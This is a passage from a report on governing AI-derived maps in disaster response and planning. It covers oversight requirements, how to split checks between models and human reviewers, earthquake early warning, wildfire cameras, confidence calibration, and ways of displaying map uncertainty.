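The Florida team went through a similar loop midway through a hurricane season, when it added address lists after Hurricane Debby. If the team had written a requirement that users be able to see the photograph behind each label, a trial would have shown that these lists were hard to check.

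A supplier can follow the process, consulting users and building prototypes, and still deliver a map on which reviewers overlook errors. Auditors should therefore ask for the evaluation results, including failures, as well as confirmation that the evaluations took place. A process centred on users can also leave out people who never use the system, such as the owner of a building that the model flags, so participation needs its own requirement.

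### Six requirements

The table below turns six principles into requirements. It draws on Yoo's checklists and the UN-Habitat toolkit, but the measures are proposals that nobody has tested as a set. It sets no thresholds because they depend on the task.

| Principle | Measure | Threshold to choose | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Share of wrong labels that reviewers correct, counting missed cases and false alarms separately | Lowest acceptable share for each | Test results; log of overrides with reasons |
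| Transparency | Share of users who can identify the image date, data gaps and least certain labels | Lowest acceptable share | Test questions and answers; version of the map |
| Data quality | Image resolution and age; distance between outlines and buildings | Coarsest image, oldest image and largest distance allowed | Provenance record for every map; list of withheld maps |
| Spatial fairness | Detection rate and precision in each area | Minimum for every area; largest gap between areas | Results by area, with sample sizes and boundaries |
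| Participation | Share of residents' comments that receive a reasoned reply; time to reply | Lowest share; longest time | Public log of comments, replies and resulting changes |
| Accountability | Share of sampled decisions that an auditor can trace to an image, model version, reviewer and decision-maker; time to resolve appeals | Lowest share; longest time | Decision logs; list of named roles; appeal records |

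For *human oversight*, the share of wrong labels that reviewers correct is a more informative measure than how often they override the model. Software can count overrides automatically, but agreement with the model reveals little about how well reviewers check its labels, and they could meet a minimum override rate by changing correct ones. To measure the share of wrong labels corrected, an organisation needs a set of cases for which it already knows the right answers.

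*Transparency* requirements often call only for publication, such as a notice on a website. The Geospatial Commission compares good practice to food packaging, which lets shoppers make sensible choices without being experts on nutrition. By that standard, a map is transparent only if its readers understand it, so the measure has to test their understanding. Experiments with map interfaces can help designers choose between ways of showing uncertainty.

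For *data quality*, Yoo recommends judging data by how well they suit a particular user and decision. As a rough guide, Baycheva-Merger and colleagues say that images at 10 to 25 cm per pixel support detailed detection, while those at 30 to 40 cm may capture only larger structures. The Dekle Beach image, at 25.3 cm, was only just outside the detailed range, yet the Florida researchers judged the model's output invalid. A general range therefore cannot replace testing the model on progressively coarser images to find where its labels become unreliable.

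*Spatial fairness* requires results for each area, because a good average can hide a district where the model fails. Nearby buildings tend to look alike, so testing a model on buildings next to those it was trained on will inflate its score. Yoo's checklist includes spatial cross-validation, in which the developer holds back whole districts for testing. This gives a better idea of how the model will perform in a new town.

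Small samples make fairness hard to judge. If a model finds 7 of the 10 damaged buildings in a district, its true detection rate there could plausibly be from about 40% to 89%. A gap between two such districts, or the lack of one, may be due to chance. The evidence should therefore include the sample size for each area, and an auditor should treat a district with a small sample as untested rather than as passed.

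For *participation*, the number of public meetings measures effort rather than influence. Yoo's checklist covers whether residents' concerns led to changes in the design or policy, and whether the organisation published them. The organisation can show this in a log. It should not set a target for the share of comments that lead to changes, since some suggestions are mistaken or contradict each other, but each deserves an answer with reasons. Baycheva-Merger and colleagues recommend involving affected communities before the city has settled on GeoAI, when residents can still say that the problem needs a different solution.

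For *accountability*, the toolkit recommends specifying who validates results, who approves decisions, who monitors performance and who updates the rules. An auditor can test this by picking 20 decisions at random and trying to reconstruct how each was made. The Locus Charter says people's ability to appeal should be proportionate to the level of detail and the potential for harm. An appeal in an enforcement case against a homeowner therefore calls for a shorter response deadline than a complaint about a citywide land-use map.

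Each threshold also needs a consequence if the system misses it, such as withholding the map, limiting its use or sending every label to a reviewer. The organisation that will use the map should set the threshold and the consequence before it sees the test results. Otherwise the supplier has an incentive to propose whatever threshold its system happens to meet.

### How boundaries change the result

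The modifiable areal unit problem complicates the fairness requirement, because the same model can look fair or unfair depending on the boundaries.

Suppose the 200 buildings on the storm map form four square blocks, and each block has 10 damaged buildings. The model finds the following numbers of them:

| | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| **North** | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| **South** | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

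If the county divides the town into northern and southern districts, the model finds 15 of 20 damaged buildings in each. The detection rate is 75% in both, so the model appears fair. Dividing the town into western and eastern districts instead gives rates of 90% and 60%, with the same model and the same damage.

The size of the areas matters as well as their position. One large district would hide the gap, while 40 tiny ones would average one damaged building each and produce mostly noise.

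The same effect can change a decision directly. If a planning authority prioritises districts where the share of buildings without permits exceeds a threshold, a small cluster of these buildings can push one district over it. A boundary through the middle of the cluster might leave both districts below the threshold.

Yoo's checklist includes a sensitivity test for this problem. In practice, the organisation should choose its main boundaries before seeing the results, repeat the analysis with at least one other plausible division, and keep both sets of results. If the results disagree, someone needs to look for the cause. In the example, a second drone flight might have photographed the eastern half at a lower resolution. The division into west and east would then be more informative and would suggest a remedy. If no such cause is apparent, the organisation should not use one set of boundaries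 to claim that the model is fair.

### When requirements conflict

Meeting one requirement can make another harder to meet. For example, a county that publishes its damage map building by building lets residents check the label on their own home, but also shows burglars which houses are probably empty. In the Geospatial Commission's survey of UK adults, 14% of respondents found it acceptable for organisations to collect location data that identify them, compared with 56% for de-identified data.

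Removing names offers limited protection on a map, because a building's location reveals its address. The Locus Charter warns more generally that location data become less anonymous as people combine them with other data about the same places.

One compromise is to publish less detail. xyHt gives the example of a company that can track individual rhinos. Publishing their exact locations would help poachers, but a coarser map could show roughly where rhinos live. Yoo suggests tiered disclosure, in which different groups see different levels of detail. For a damage map, the public could see totals for each block, owners could look up their own building, and reviewers and auditors could see everything.

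However, publishing less detail makes it harder to check whether the model is fair. Totals for each block can hide the buildings where the model fails, and whoever draws the blocks influences which differences the public can see. An independent auditor with access to the full data can partly make up for this, but residents then have to trust the auditor.

Accountability can also conflict with privacy. An auditor needs the original image and the logs to reconstruct a decision, but the Locus Charter favours using no more personal data than necessary. An organisation can address this by keeping records for a fixed period that covers the time allowed for appeals and any legal minimum, then deleting what it no longer needs.

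Fairness can also conflict with overall accuracy. A model adjusted to perform better in poorly mapped districts may perform slightly worse elsewhere. For a rescue map, a county might accept a few more errors overall to avoid missing most of the damage in one neighbourhood.

Yoo recommends documenting how an organisation balances such conflicts, for example in an impact assessment. The record should name the person who made the choice and give the reasons. Without this requirement, whoever configures the software may make the choice, and residents will have no documented decision to contest.

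## Dividing the work between model, reviewer and decision-maker

A program's default settings can also determine who checks which outputs, for example by showing reviewers only the buildings labelled "destroyed". An organisation can decide this deliberately by working through three steps before it uses a system.

### A procedure for allocating the checks

The first step is to list every decision that the output feeds. One map usually feeds several, and they rarely need the same checking.

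The second step is to record, for each decision, the time available, the cost of each kind of error, and whether anyone can undo the action. For a storm map, the record might look like this:

| Decision | Time available | Worse error | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which street a crew visits first | Minutes to hours | Missed damage | The agency can redirect a crew but not recover lost time |
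| Which households receive aid | Days | Missed damage | Mostly; the agency can pay late |
| Which buildings to demolish | Weeks | False alarm | No |

The time available for review runs from when the reviewer receives the output to the last moment when a decision would still help. This is shorter than the lead time a supplier advertises. Matias and Brandt (2026) report in *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience* that Google predicts urban flash floods up to 24 hours ahead, river floods up to seven days and cyclones up to 15 days. If an evacuation takes 20 hours, a 24-hour flash-flood forecast leaves at most four hours for checking.

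How sure the model must be before someone acts depends on the relative harm of a false alarm and a missed case. Suppose that overlooking a damaged house is nine times as harmful as visiting an undamaged one. If *p* is the probability that the damage is real, a visit is worthwhile when 9*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 10%. In general, the threshold is the harm of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two harms. For demolition the ratio might be reversed, which gives a threshold of 90%. A label with a 50% probability would then justify a visit but not demolition. Nobody knows these harms exactly, but writing down the ratio lets people dispute it. The calculation also assumes that the model's scores are well-calibrated probabilities.

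The third step is to choose among five arrangements, or combine them:

- *Check every output.* Only this arrangement gives a person the chance to catch every miss and every false alarm. The work grows with the number of outputs, and reviewers who have to hurry may check badly. It suits small batches and irreversible actions, such as a demolition list.
- *Check flagged outputs.* Reviewers look only at what the model reports, such as damage or smoke. This removes false alarms cheaply when real cases are rare, but nobody sees the misses.
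- *Check a sample.* A random sample shows how often the whole map is wrong, misses included. It corrects few errors, so it suits decisions that someone can still reverse.
- *Pass uncertain cases to people.* The model's confident labels stand and reviewers get the rest. This directs effort to the likeliest errors if the confidence scores are reliable. Confident mistakes go through unchecked.
- *Act first and review later.* Nothing is faster. The review can improve the next decision but can only repair harm that is still reparable, so the action itself has to be cheap and brief.

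### An invented example: 12,000 buildings and six analysts

A county has a damage map of 12,000 buildings, and its crews leave in three hours. Checking one building takes 20 seconds, so checking them all would take 66.7 person-hours. The county's six analysts can supply 18 person-hours, enough to check 3,240 buildings, or 27% of the map. Checking every building before the crews leave would take 23 analysts.

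Suppose the model has mislabelled 1,200 buildings and the analysts correct every wrong label they see, although real reviewers miss some. The number of labels they correct then depends on how the county picks the 3,240 buildings for review.

| Buildings chosen by | Wrong labels corrected | What stays unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | 720, if 60% of the errors are among the least certain labels | 480 errors that the model made confidently |
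| Consequence, such as hospitals, care homes and blocks of flats | About 324, if errors are as common there as elsewhere | About 876 errors, mostly on ordinary houses |
| Chance | About 324 | About 876 errors anywhere, perhaps including a hospital |

Choosing labels to review by the model's uncertainty corrects the most labels here, but only because of the assumed 60%. If the building outlines in one district are misaligned and fall on lawns, the model may confidently label the whole district undamaged, and no analyst will check it.

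Choosing which labels to review by the consequences of an error corrects no more labels than choosing at random, but the corrections matter more. The method relies on a list of important buildings, so an informal care home that is missing from the county's records gets no priority.

The county can estimate the map's error rate only from the random choice. If 324 of the 3,240 labels are wrong, the error rate for the whole map is about 10%, give or take one percentage point. The other two methods can't provide this estimate because the buildings they select are not typical.

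A sensible plan would combine the three. The analysts could start with a random sample of 300 buildings, which would take the six of them about 17 minutes and estimate the error rate to within three or four percentage points. They could then check the most consequential buildings, followed by the least certain labels. If the random sample includes many wrong labels with high confidence scores, the county will know early that the scores are unreliable and can warn its crews.

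The county could also change the time allowed for each building. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025), a review of 51 studies, describes an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues. Participants disagreed with wrong AI predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25 seconds.

If those rates held for randomly chosen buildings on this map, which is a big assumption, 10-second checks would catch about 311 wrong labels and 25-second checks only about 174, because analysts would check far fewer buildings at the slower pace. However, each building checked quickly would be less trustworthy, and hurrying might also lead analysts to change more correct labels to wrong ones, which these figures do not cover. A reasonable compromise would be to check houses quickly and hospitals slowly. Rastogi and colleagues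 proposed giving people more time when the model's confidence is low, and found that this, combined with explanations, made the joint decisions more accurate.

### Seconds: earthquake early warning

Sometimes nobody has time to check a system's output before it is used. The best-documented case is ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs for California, Oregon and Washington. It uses seismological algorithms rather than a trained image model, but it raises the same problem of how to divide the work. Sensors pick up the first waves of an earthquake, and software estimates its location, its magnitude and the shaking to expect. If the estimates exceed set thresholds, the system publishes an alert.

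People need 5 to 15 seconds to drop, take cover and hold on, according to *ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025). Delivering the alert takes another 0.5 to 5 seconds for many users. A 20-second check like the county's would often last longer than the warning.

People therefore do their part beforehand, mainly by setting thresholds. USGS and the state emergency agencies set minimum levels, and the organisations that deliver the alerts choose their own thresholds at or above those levels. The government's wireless alerts go out for an estimated magnitude of 5.0 or more, to areas where most people should feel the shaking. The MyShake app starts at 4.5 and covers a wider area. Lux, Smith and colleagues (2024) explain in *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system* that this lower threshold was deliberately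 set below the level at which damage is likely, because the system sometimes underestimates magnitude.

A threshold can also be too low. The *Revised Technical Implementation Plan for the ShakeAlert System* (Given, Allen and colleagues, 2018) warned of "alert fatigue", where people start to ignore alerts because they receive too many. The plan let technical users, such as railways, receive alerts from magnitude 3.5 and decide when to act, since they know the consequences of a needless stop.

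The same plan set two limits on errors before public alerts began. The system should miss no more than one in ten earthquakes above the target magnitude, and no more than one in ten alerts should be false. Lux and colleagues counted 95 events at or above the public threshold between October 2019 and September 2023, and 94 of them were real earthquakes. The system produced no result for four other earthquakes and located three so badly that they counted as missed.

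On 4 December 2025, however, people as far away as San Francisco received phone alerts for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada that had not happened. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the alert to five sensor stations. Three had faulty communications, one had a broken seismometer and one picked up local noise. The automatic safeguards against such signals were insufficient. Once the alert had gone out, people could only prevent a repeat. *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025) reports that operators temporarily disconnected some of the Nevada stations.

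Such a system can raise few false alarms and still fail to warn people in danger. Google's Android phones also detect earthquakes, and by March 2024 only three of their 1,279 alerts had been false, according to Live Science. But the system badly underestimated the magnitude 7.8 earthquake that struck Turkey in February 2023. The Decoder reports that Google sent its loudest alert to 469 people, while later simulations showed that up to ten million should have received one. Whoever sets rules in advance has to test them on rare, extreme events. ShakeAlert's developers learned this in 2019, when a magnitude 7.1 earthquake near Ridgecrest, California, exposed weaknesses that their tests on mostly smaller earthquakes had not. They have since added many more large earthquakes to the tests.

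### Minutes: wildfire cameras

When a wildfire starts, a person has a few minutes to look at the images. ALERTCalifornia, the University of California San Diego's network of more than 1,200 cameras, processes over 7 million images a day, according to Microsoft. Checking them all at one second per image would keep 81 people busy around the clock, so people check only the images that the software flags.

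The software looks for smoke and alerts dispatch centres to possible fires, which a person verifies before anyone sends an engine. Government Technology's *AI Cameras Are Spotting California Wildfires Before Humans Call 911* describes a camera alert that arrived at 2:33 a.m., before any emergency call. Staff at the command centre confirmed it, and a crew put the fire out before it spread beyond a patch 30 feet square. KESQ, a local broadcaster, reports that intelligence centres also receive the alerts, so written procedures should name which centre confirms them.

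In Arizona, the reviewer and the decision-maker work for different organisations. *Oregon and other states across the wildfire-prone Western US are using AI* (Pineda and Peterson, 2026) describes how analysts first ruled out cloud and dust in a camera image, then alerted the state forest service and a utility. Firefighters contained the fire at under 7 acres. This division spares the agencies many false alarms, but they never hear about a real fire that an analyst dismisses. Patrick Roberts of the research group RAND points out that after a fire is confirmed, someone still has to decide whether to send help, where to send it and whether to evacuate.

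Of the 7,553 wildfires in the area that the state fire agency, Cal Fire, covered in 2024, the cameras detected 1,668 (22%), including 636 before anyone called 911. *AI Camera Network Boosts Early California Wildfire Detection* (Jacobs, 2026) reports more recent Cal Fire figures of about 3,600 incidents detected in 12 months, more than half of them before the first call. None of these accounts gives the number of alerts that staff rejected or how many of those were fires, so they don't show how well staff confirm alerts.

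Confirming alerts also can't catch a fire that no camera sees. *Rapid drone-based wildfire detection at a fraction of current prevention spending* (2026), which proposes a rival system, estimates that 49.8% of 817 Californian fires in 2024 started within 10 km of a camera and 92.8% within 32 km. These figures are upper limits on the share of fires that cameras could detect, because they don't account for smoke that goes unnoticed within range.

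Human review can fail when a system raises too many alerts. Portugal's CICLOPE wildfire detection system covers 2.7 million hectares, and staff confirm its alarms by hand. Gonçalves, Brandão and Ferreira (2024) report in *Wildfire Detection With Deep Learning* that false alarms overwhelm the control centres, obscure real alarms and erode operators' trust. They propose a second model that rechecks each alarm. In tests on CICLOPE images, it was 99.7% accurate, with a false alarm rate of 0.20%.

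A filter like this can save reviewers work, but they never see the real alarms it removes, so staff should regularly check a sample of the removed alarms. The choice of model also matters. *AI4Fire* (2026) tested six general-purpose AI models on 112 images with smoke. The models detected smoke in only 51% to 64% of the images, or 55% to 74% when also given an earlier image from the same camera, so as filters they would discard many real fires.

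### Months: land-use plans

A land-use plan takes months or longer to prepare, so acting first and reviewing later is hard to justify. Even so, six analysts could not easily check everything. Checking eThekwini's 1.5 million building footprints at 20 seconds each would take them 8,333 person-hours, or about 35 weeks of full-time work.

A planning office has time for more selective checks. It could check 400 random parcels in each of 20 districts, which would take one analyst a little over a week and give each district's error rate to within five percentage points. It could also check every parcel where the plan would change what an owner may do, and let residents correct the map before the council votes. These checks are worth the effort because an error in an adopted plan can affect people for years, whereas a false earthquake alert is over in minutes.

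### Does the evidence support delegating decisions?

Some researchers would go further and let software make the decisions. The most direct evidence for this comes from *Structured AI decision-making in disaster management* (Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025, *Scientific Reports*), which reports that an AI agent was 38.93% more accurate than people with disaster experience.

Each trial had up to five stages. The agent or person judged whether a social media post was informative about a disaster, what kind of humanitarian need it concerned, and how severe the damage was in a post, a satellite image and a drone image. At each stage, the agent received a trained classifier's confidence scores for the possible answers, but never the images themselves. It learned by trial and error to pick an answer or request more data, gaining 1 point for a correct answer and losing 5 for a wrong one and 1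 for each request.

The human group were 61 volunteers, disaster victims and "stakeholders" in disaster management, recruited through social media and personal contacts. Only 12 were stakeholders. The participants answered in a web application, without the classifiers' scores. They were right 63.34% of the time and the agent 88%, a gap of about 25 percentage points (the 38.93% is the relative difference). Picking the classifier's highest-scoring answer was right 82% of the time, so most of the agent's advantage came from the classifiers.

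This study is weak support for delegation. The task was to label old images, and a wrong label lowered the score. Nobody had to decide which of two streets to send a single crew to. The study also compared software alone with people alone, so it did not test whether a reviewer who sees the model's output improves on it.

The scoring may also have favoured the software. The researchers merged damage categories differently at each stage, so minor damage counted as "major damage" in satellite images but as "no damage" in drone images. The classifiers learned these conventions from thousands of examples, while people had a short training section. Stakeholders scored 65.22% and victims 65.80%, which suggests that the task made little use of professional experience. Requesting more data also brought up a different image instead of a better view of the same one, whereas a rescue worker can't switch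 to a house that is easier to assess.

Some of the agent's results also conflict. Dcruz and colleagues report that it earned the perfect score of 5 in 1,736 of 1,809 trials but averaged only 1.4. With that many perfect scores, the average would be at least about 4.6, even if every other trial had earned the stated minimum of −5.

The study gives a reason to let classifiers sort incoming images, where a mistake does little harm and a person can still look, but no reason to let software order an evacuation or call off a search. Dcruz and colleagues themselves consider safety mechanisms essential for irreversible decisions.

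### When nobody can check in time

If the procedure shows that no person can check an output before it takes effect, the organisation has three options.

It can *narrow the use* to actions that do little harm when the output is wrong. ShakeAlert can run without a reviewer largely because its alerts lead to actions such as taking cover for a short time or slowing a train. A damage map used only to set the order of visits also meets this condition.

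The organisation can *set conservative thresholds*. Which threshold is conservative depends on which error is worse, so it is low for an alarm that only makes people look and high for an action that hurts someone if it is mistaken. The organisation should set a separate target for the cases that matter most, because a detector can meet its overall target and still fall short on them. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) set two detectors to catch 95% of all images with fire or smoke. Both caught over 99% of images that showed fire and smoke together, but only 91.8% and 91.4% of those that showed smoke alone, which is often the first sign of a wildfire.

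The organisation can also decide *not to deploy* the system. This is the right choice when a mistake would be severe and irreversible and no threshold keeps both kinds of error tolerable, or when nobody has measured the errors. For example, it should not deploy a program that removes every "undamaged" building from the search list without a check. Not deploying a system also has risks, since emergency calls and foot patrols miss things too, so the organisation should compare the system's errors with those of the process it would replace.

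## Designing maps and explanations that reveal errors

When people have time to check an output, the display limits what they can find. Information that would raise doubts, such as the image's date or the model's score, usually exists somewhere in the process but tends to be lost when someone turns the output into a clean map.

### Why a finished map looks too certain

*Sharp boundaries* suggest that the ground differs on either side of a line. The best-studied example is the "cone of uncertainty", which the US National Hurricane Center draws around a storm's forecast path. Its border is based on past forecast errors, and the storm's centre stays inside it only about two thirds of the time. Medical Xpress (2021) describes experiments in which Colorado State University students decided whether to evacuate a town. They usually chose to evacuate if the town was inside the cone and to stay if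 it was outside, with an abrupt change at the border, although the danger extends beyond it. Shading that fades as the probability falls removes this false edge, as do nested contours labelled with their probabilities.

*Hidden thresholds* can make similar predictions look very different. Suppose a flood model predicts 29 cm of water at one house and 31 cm at the next, and the software colours everything above 30 cm red and everything else green. *Decision‐making under flood predictions*, a British survey about coastal property, used a red and green map of this kind and acknowledges that it may have pushed people towards extreme choices and looked like a record of actual flooding instead of a risk. Designers can address this by printing the threshold in the legend, showing the predicted depth for each house, and letting the reviewer move the threshold with a slider. The reviewer can then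 check the houses that change colour after a small move.

Official categories can have the same effect. In *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (2026), one participant noted that the wind speeds separating tropical storms from hurricanes are precise but do not necessarily convey a storm's potential impact.

Aggregation hides where a model fails. Satpathy and Lingaraju (2026), in *Designing Explainable GeoAI Systems for Spatial Risk Decision Support*, modelled the burden of mental illness in 8,850 Californian census tracts. The model explained 85% of the variation, yet its errors clustered geographically. A second map showing the errors at checked locations would expose such clusters. A damage map should also let users open a coloured block to see its individual buildings and how many of them the model assessed.

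Old imagery looks as current as new imagery, and one seamless map can combine photographs from several days. Drawing the seams and printing a date on each part shows users how old each part is. A planning office can also list the building and demolition permits it has issued since the photographs were taken, because the imagery is most likely to be out of date for the parcels those permits cover.

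If a damage map colours only damaged buildings, an uncoloured house looks safe even though the drone may never have flown over it. The map needs one colour for "no damage visible", a hatched pattern for "not photographed", and a third mark for buildings that the model could not classify.

### What a reviewer needs beside each label

A better map helps reviewers decide where to look. To judge a single label, they also need the evidence behind it.

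| Item | What to show | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Source image | The full-resolution photograph, with a button that hides the model's colours | A label that does not match the building |
| Date | When the camera took the image, and when the storm or other event occurred | Later damage, or a building that no longer exists |
| Resolution | Centimetres per pixel, next to the coarsest resolution at which the model passed its tests | Detail lost before the model saw the image |
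| Alignment | The building outline drawn over the photograph | A label that describes the lawn, as could happen in Florida |
| Confidence | A calibrated score and the second most likely label | A near tie that the map presents as certain |
| Resemblance to the training data | Whether developers tested the model on this hazard, building type, region and kind of camera | A confident guess about an unfamiliar place |

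Resemblance is the hardest of these to show, because a model can give a high score to a building unlike any in its training data. A simple warning might be "tested on hurricanes only". Developers can also compare the numerical summary that the model computes for each image with the summaries of its training images, and flag the images that are least similar. The label on a flagged image may still be correct, but the model's test results are a poor guide to whether it is.

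For reviewers under time pressure, the main screen should show dates and warnings from the start and keep everything else one click away. Buyers will probably have to ask for these features. *Toward Governance-Aware Autonomous GIS* (2026), a review of ethical and privacy risks, cites a 2024 finding by Marasinghe and colleagues that most urban GeoAI tools lack sufficient documentation, feedback loops or performance figures for stakeholders to review.

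### When a confidence score deserves confidence

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. The way a model produces its scores doesn't guarantee this, so someone has to check.

Suppose a model has labelled thousands of buildings "destroyed". A county sends inspectors to 500 of them, chosen at random, and groups the results by the model's score:

| Average score | Buildings inspected | Really destroyed | Share correct |
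|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| 80% | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| 60% | 100 | 58 | 58% |

The model is overconfident, especially where its scores are highest. If demolition requires a probability of at least 90%, as in the earlier example, buildings in the top group qualify according to their scores but not according to the inspections. The inspections suggest that about 200 of every 1,000 such buildings are labelled wrongly, rather than the 50 implied by the scores.

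The county can correct the display without retraining the model by showing 80% wherever the model's score is around 95%. The displayed scores would then better match how often the labels are correct, but the labels would be no more accurate. A model that gave all 500 buildings the same score of 71.6%, the overall share correct, would be perfectly calibrated on this sample, but its scores would be useless for deciding which buildings to check first.

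Calibration can also fail when conditions change, so the county should repeat the check after a different kind of storm or with coarser images. The result depends on what the county compares the model's labels with. If it had used labels that people assigned from the same satellite images, the scores might have looked excellent without matching the state of the buildings.

### The same buildings from a drone and a satellite

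*Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the choice of image matters by comparing damage labels for 15,814 buildings that appeared in both drone and satellite images after Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey. About 90% of the buildings were photographed after Ian.

People assigned all the labels, so the study concerns the images and not any particular model. The drone labels came from an existing dataset. For the satellite images, 83 annotators from two high schools used the same scale, which runs from "no damage" through "minor" and "major damage" to "destroyed", plus a class for outlines that contain no building. They produced 33,434 labels, more than the number of buildings, because most buildings appeared in several satellite images. Reviewers then checked these labels in two stages without seeing the drone photographs or labels. The study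 left out one site where the flooding had changed substantially between the drone and satellite images.

The drone and satellite labels disagreed for 29.02% of the buildings, or about 4,600. This is the most favourable figure, because when a building had more than one satellite label, the researchers used whichever matched the drone label. The disagreement was 32% when they used the satellite image taken closest in time to the drone image, and 36% when they used the least favourable label.

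Satellite labels generally showed less damage than drone labels. Buildings labelled "major damage" from drone images were about 2.4 times as likely to be labelled "no damage" or "minor damage" from satellite images as "major damage". The two sources gave similar counts of destroyed buildings, presumably because a collapsed house is easier to see from orbit than missing roof tiles.

Inconsistent labelling of the satellite images cannot explain most of this gap, because the labels differed in only 7.4% of pairs of satellite images of the same building. The researchers had only one drone view of each building, so they could not measure how much the drone labels vary.

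A drone pixel covered 2 to 5 cm and a satellite pixel 30 to 80 cm, but the finer detail does not guarantee that the drone labels are correct. The study had no ground inspections, and flood damage may not be visible from above, so both labels for a house could be wrong. Manzini and colleagues found eleven aerial image datasets for training damage models, and all of them also take their labels from images alone. A model could reproduce such labels perfectly and still disagree with another source about 29% of the time.

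The researchers identify three risks:

- Wrong labels could send crews and money to the wrong places, or delay aid to people who need it.
- Managers could lose trust in the model in the middle of an operation, leaving staff to inspect an unmanageable number of images by hand.
- After repeated failures, agencies could reject the technology altogether.

Something close to the first and third has already happened without AI. After Hurricane Laura, people misjudged damage in drone images of Lake Charles, Louisiana, which led to the demolition of repairable houses. The agencies then rejected virtual inspections for future disasters.

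### Why checking the model's own image is not enough

The study's review process also shows that a second look at the same image can add little. In the second stage, a committee discussed every satellite label and changed 23.9% of them, which made the labels more consistent with the damage scale and with what the images showed. The disagreement of at least 29% remained after this review, which could not reveal cracks narrower than a pixel.

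A county reviewer can easily repeat a model's error by checking its label against the same image the model used. Suppose a model labels a house "undamaged" from a satellite image, and two reviewers open that image, see an intact roof and approve the label. If floodwater has ruined the ground floor, all three are wrong because the image doesn't show the damage. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since they all relied on the same image.

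Reviewers can correct this kind of error only with evidence that the model did not have, such as a drone photograph, a street-level picture, a resident's report or a visit. There is no time to collect this evidence for every building in the first hours, but a county can collect it for a random sample and for houses where readily available information already contradicts the label, such as an emergency call from an address labelled "undamaged".

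The wording on a map can also help reveal errors. An image can support the label "no damage visible at 30 cm per pixel", but not "no damage". Manzini and colleagues argue that a system should not give a single label based on a single view. It could instead give a calibrated range, such as "none to minor", that reflects how much labels vary between kinds of image.

### How people read uncertainty on a map

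Designers can show uncertainty in many ways, including fuzzy boundaries, blur, transparency and lines that look hand-drawn. In *Geovisualization*, a review of the past decade, Andrienko and Andrienko (2025) still list communicating uncertainty in ways that support decisions as one of the field's challenges. This is difficult partly because a display that corrects one misreading can cause another.

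*Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017) describes three experiments with students in Utah, few of whom had experienced a hurricane. In the first, 179 students saw either the hurricane cone or a set of individual possible tracks, and estimated the storm's size or wind speed if it reached an oil rig. The cone widens because the forecast becomes less certain, but 70% of the students who saw it thought it showed the storm growing, compared with 39% of those who saw the tracks. Cohen's *d*, the difference in averages divided by the typical spread of the answers, was 0.66, which is conventionally a medium-sized effect.

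The tracks misled people in a different way, by biasing them towards locations on a track. In the second experiment, 43 students saw two oil rigs about 100 km apart and chose the one that would suffer more damage. The correct answer was always the rig nearer the centre of the forecast. Students chose the farther rig in 44% of trials (304 of 688) when it lay on a drawn track, but in only 2% (12 of 688) when the nearer rig did. A third experiment, in which 35 students could also answer "equal damage", found the same bias.

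The drawn tracks are only a sample of the possible paths, so a gap between two of them is not a safe place. Viewers could also mistake gaps for safe places on a flood map that overlays a few simulated shorelines. Padilla and colleagues recommend choosing the display according to the viewer's task. Their results suggest that tracks are better for showing the general spread of a forecast but risky for judging a single address.

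The Colorado State experiments also tested an animated set of possible paths, nicknamed "zoomies". Evacuation rates then fell gradually with distance instead of dropping at a border. Witt, Clegg and colleagues, psychologists at the university, found that such animations made people consider evacuation more at places far from the most likely path but still at risk. They also found that evacuation rates were lower elsewhere, so an emergency manager would want to know how much danger those places were in before switching to the animations.

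The choice of symbol sometimes makes little practical difference. *Evaluating the impact of visualization of risk upon emergency route-planning* (Cheong, Kinkeldey and colleagues, 2019) compared six types of symbol for showing the risk of a blocked road, including red shading, warning signs and blue stripes. In the study, 58 students each planned 48 routes through a road network during a flood and earned a small payment for every route that stayed open. No symbol led to significantly more open routes overall. The largest gap was between red shading and blue stripes, with routes planned using red shading on average 3 percentage points more likely to be blocked. But on the harder of two street layouts, the odds of an open route were 1.63 times as high with red shading as with blue shading.

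These participants had no time limit. Cheong and colleagues also describe their earlier wildfire experiments, in which the display hardly mattered when people had time to think but did when they had to hurry. Under pressure, a spectrum of colours worked better than shading that followed cartographic principles more closely. An emergency centre should therefore test its maps with a time limit.

A written statement of confidence can change decisions too. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) reports three experiments with 923 non-experts in total, who played a grid operator deciding whether to cut the power before high winds could start a wildfire. Adding a note that forecasters had low or high confidence changed the pattern of participants' decisions, and some icons and colours had similar effects to text. The forecasts were line charts, so the result may not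 carry over to maps.

The same paper cites earlier experiments in which people acted more cautiously when a chart showed a 95% interval than when it showed a 50% interval. Apparently they checked whether the band crossed the danger line, and a wider band crosses it sooner even if the forecast is identical. A designer can therefore choose a band whose edge matches the probability at which someone should act.

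Suppliers sometimes worry that showing uncertainty will make people distrust a map, and some evidence supports them. In *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps*, Srivastava, Lei and colleagues (2026) asked 161 American adults to rate maps of topics such as housing and crime. One group saw sharp circles, and the other saw circles that were blurrier where the data were less certain. Showing uncertainty reduced the odds of a higher trust rating by 63% (an odds ratio of 0.37). The reduction was larger on maps with more uncertainty, and trust in maps with mostly low uncertainty did not differ significantly from trust in maps that showed none. Ratings of the maps as "honest" and "fair" did not change significantly.

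This is a poor argument for hiding uncertainty, because people ought to trust an uncertain map less. But the experiment does not show whether participants distrusted the right parts, because the researchers assigned the uncertainty levels artificially and asked for an impression of each map as a whole.

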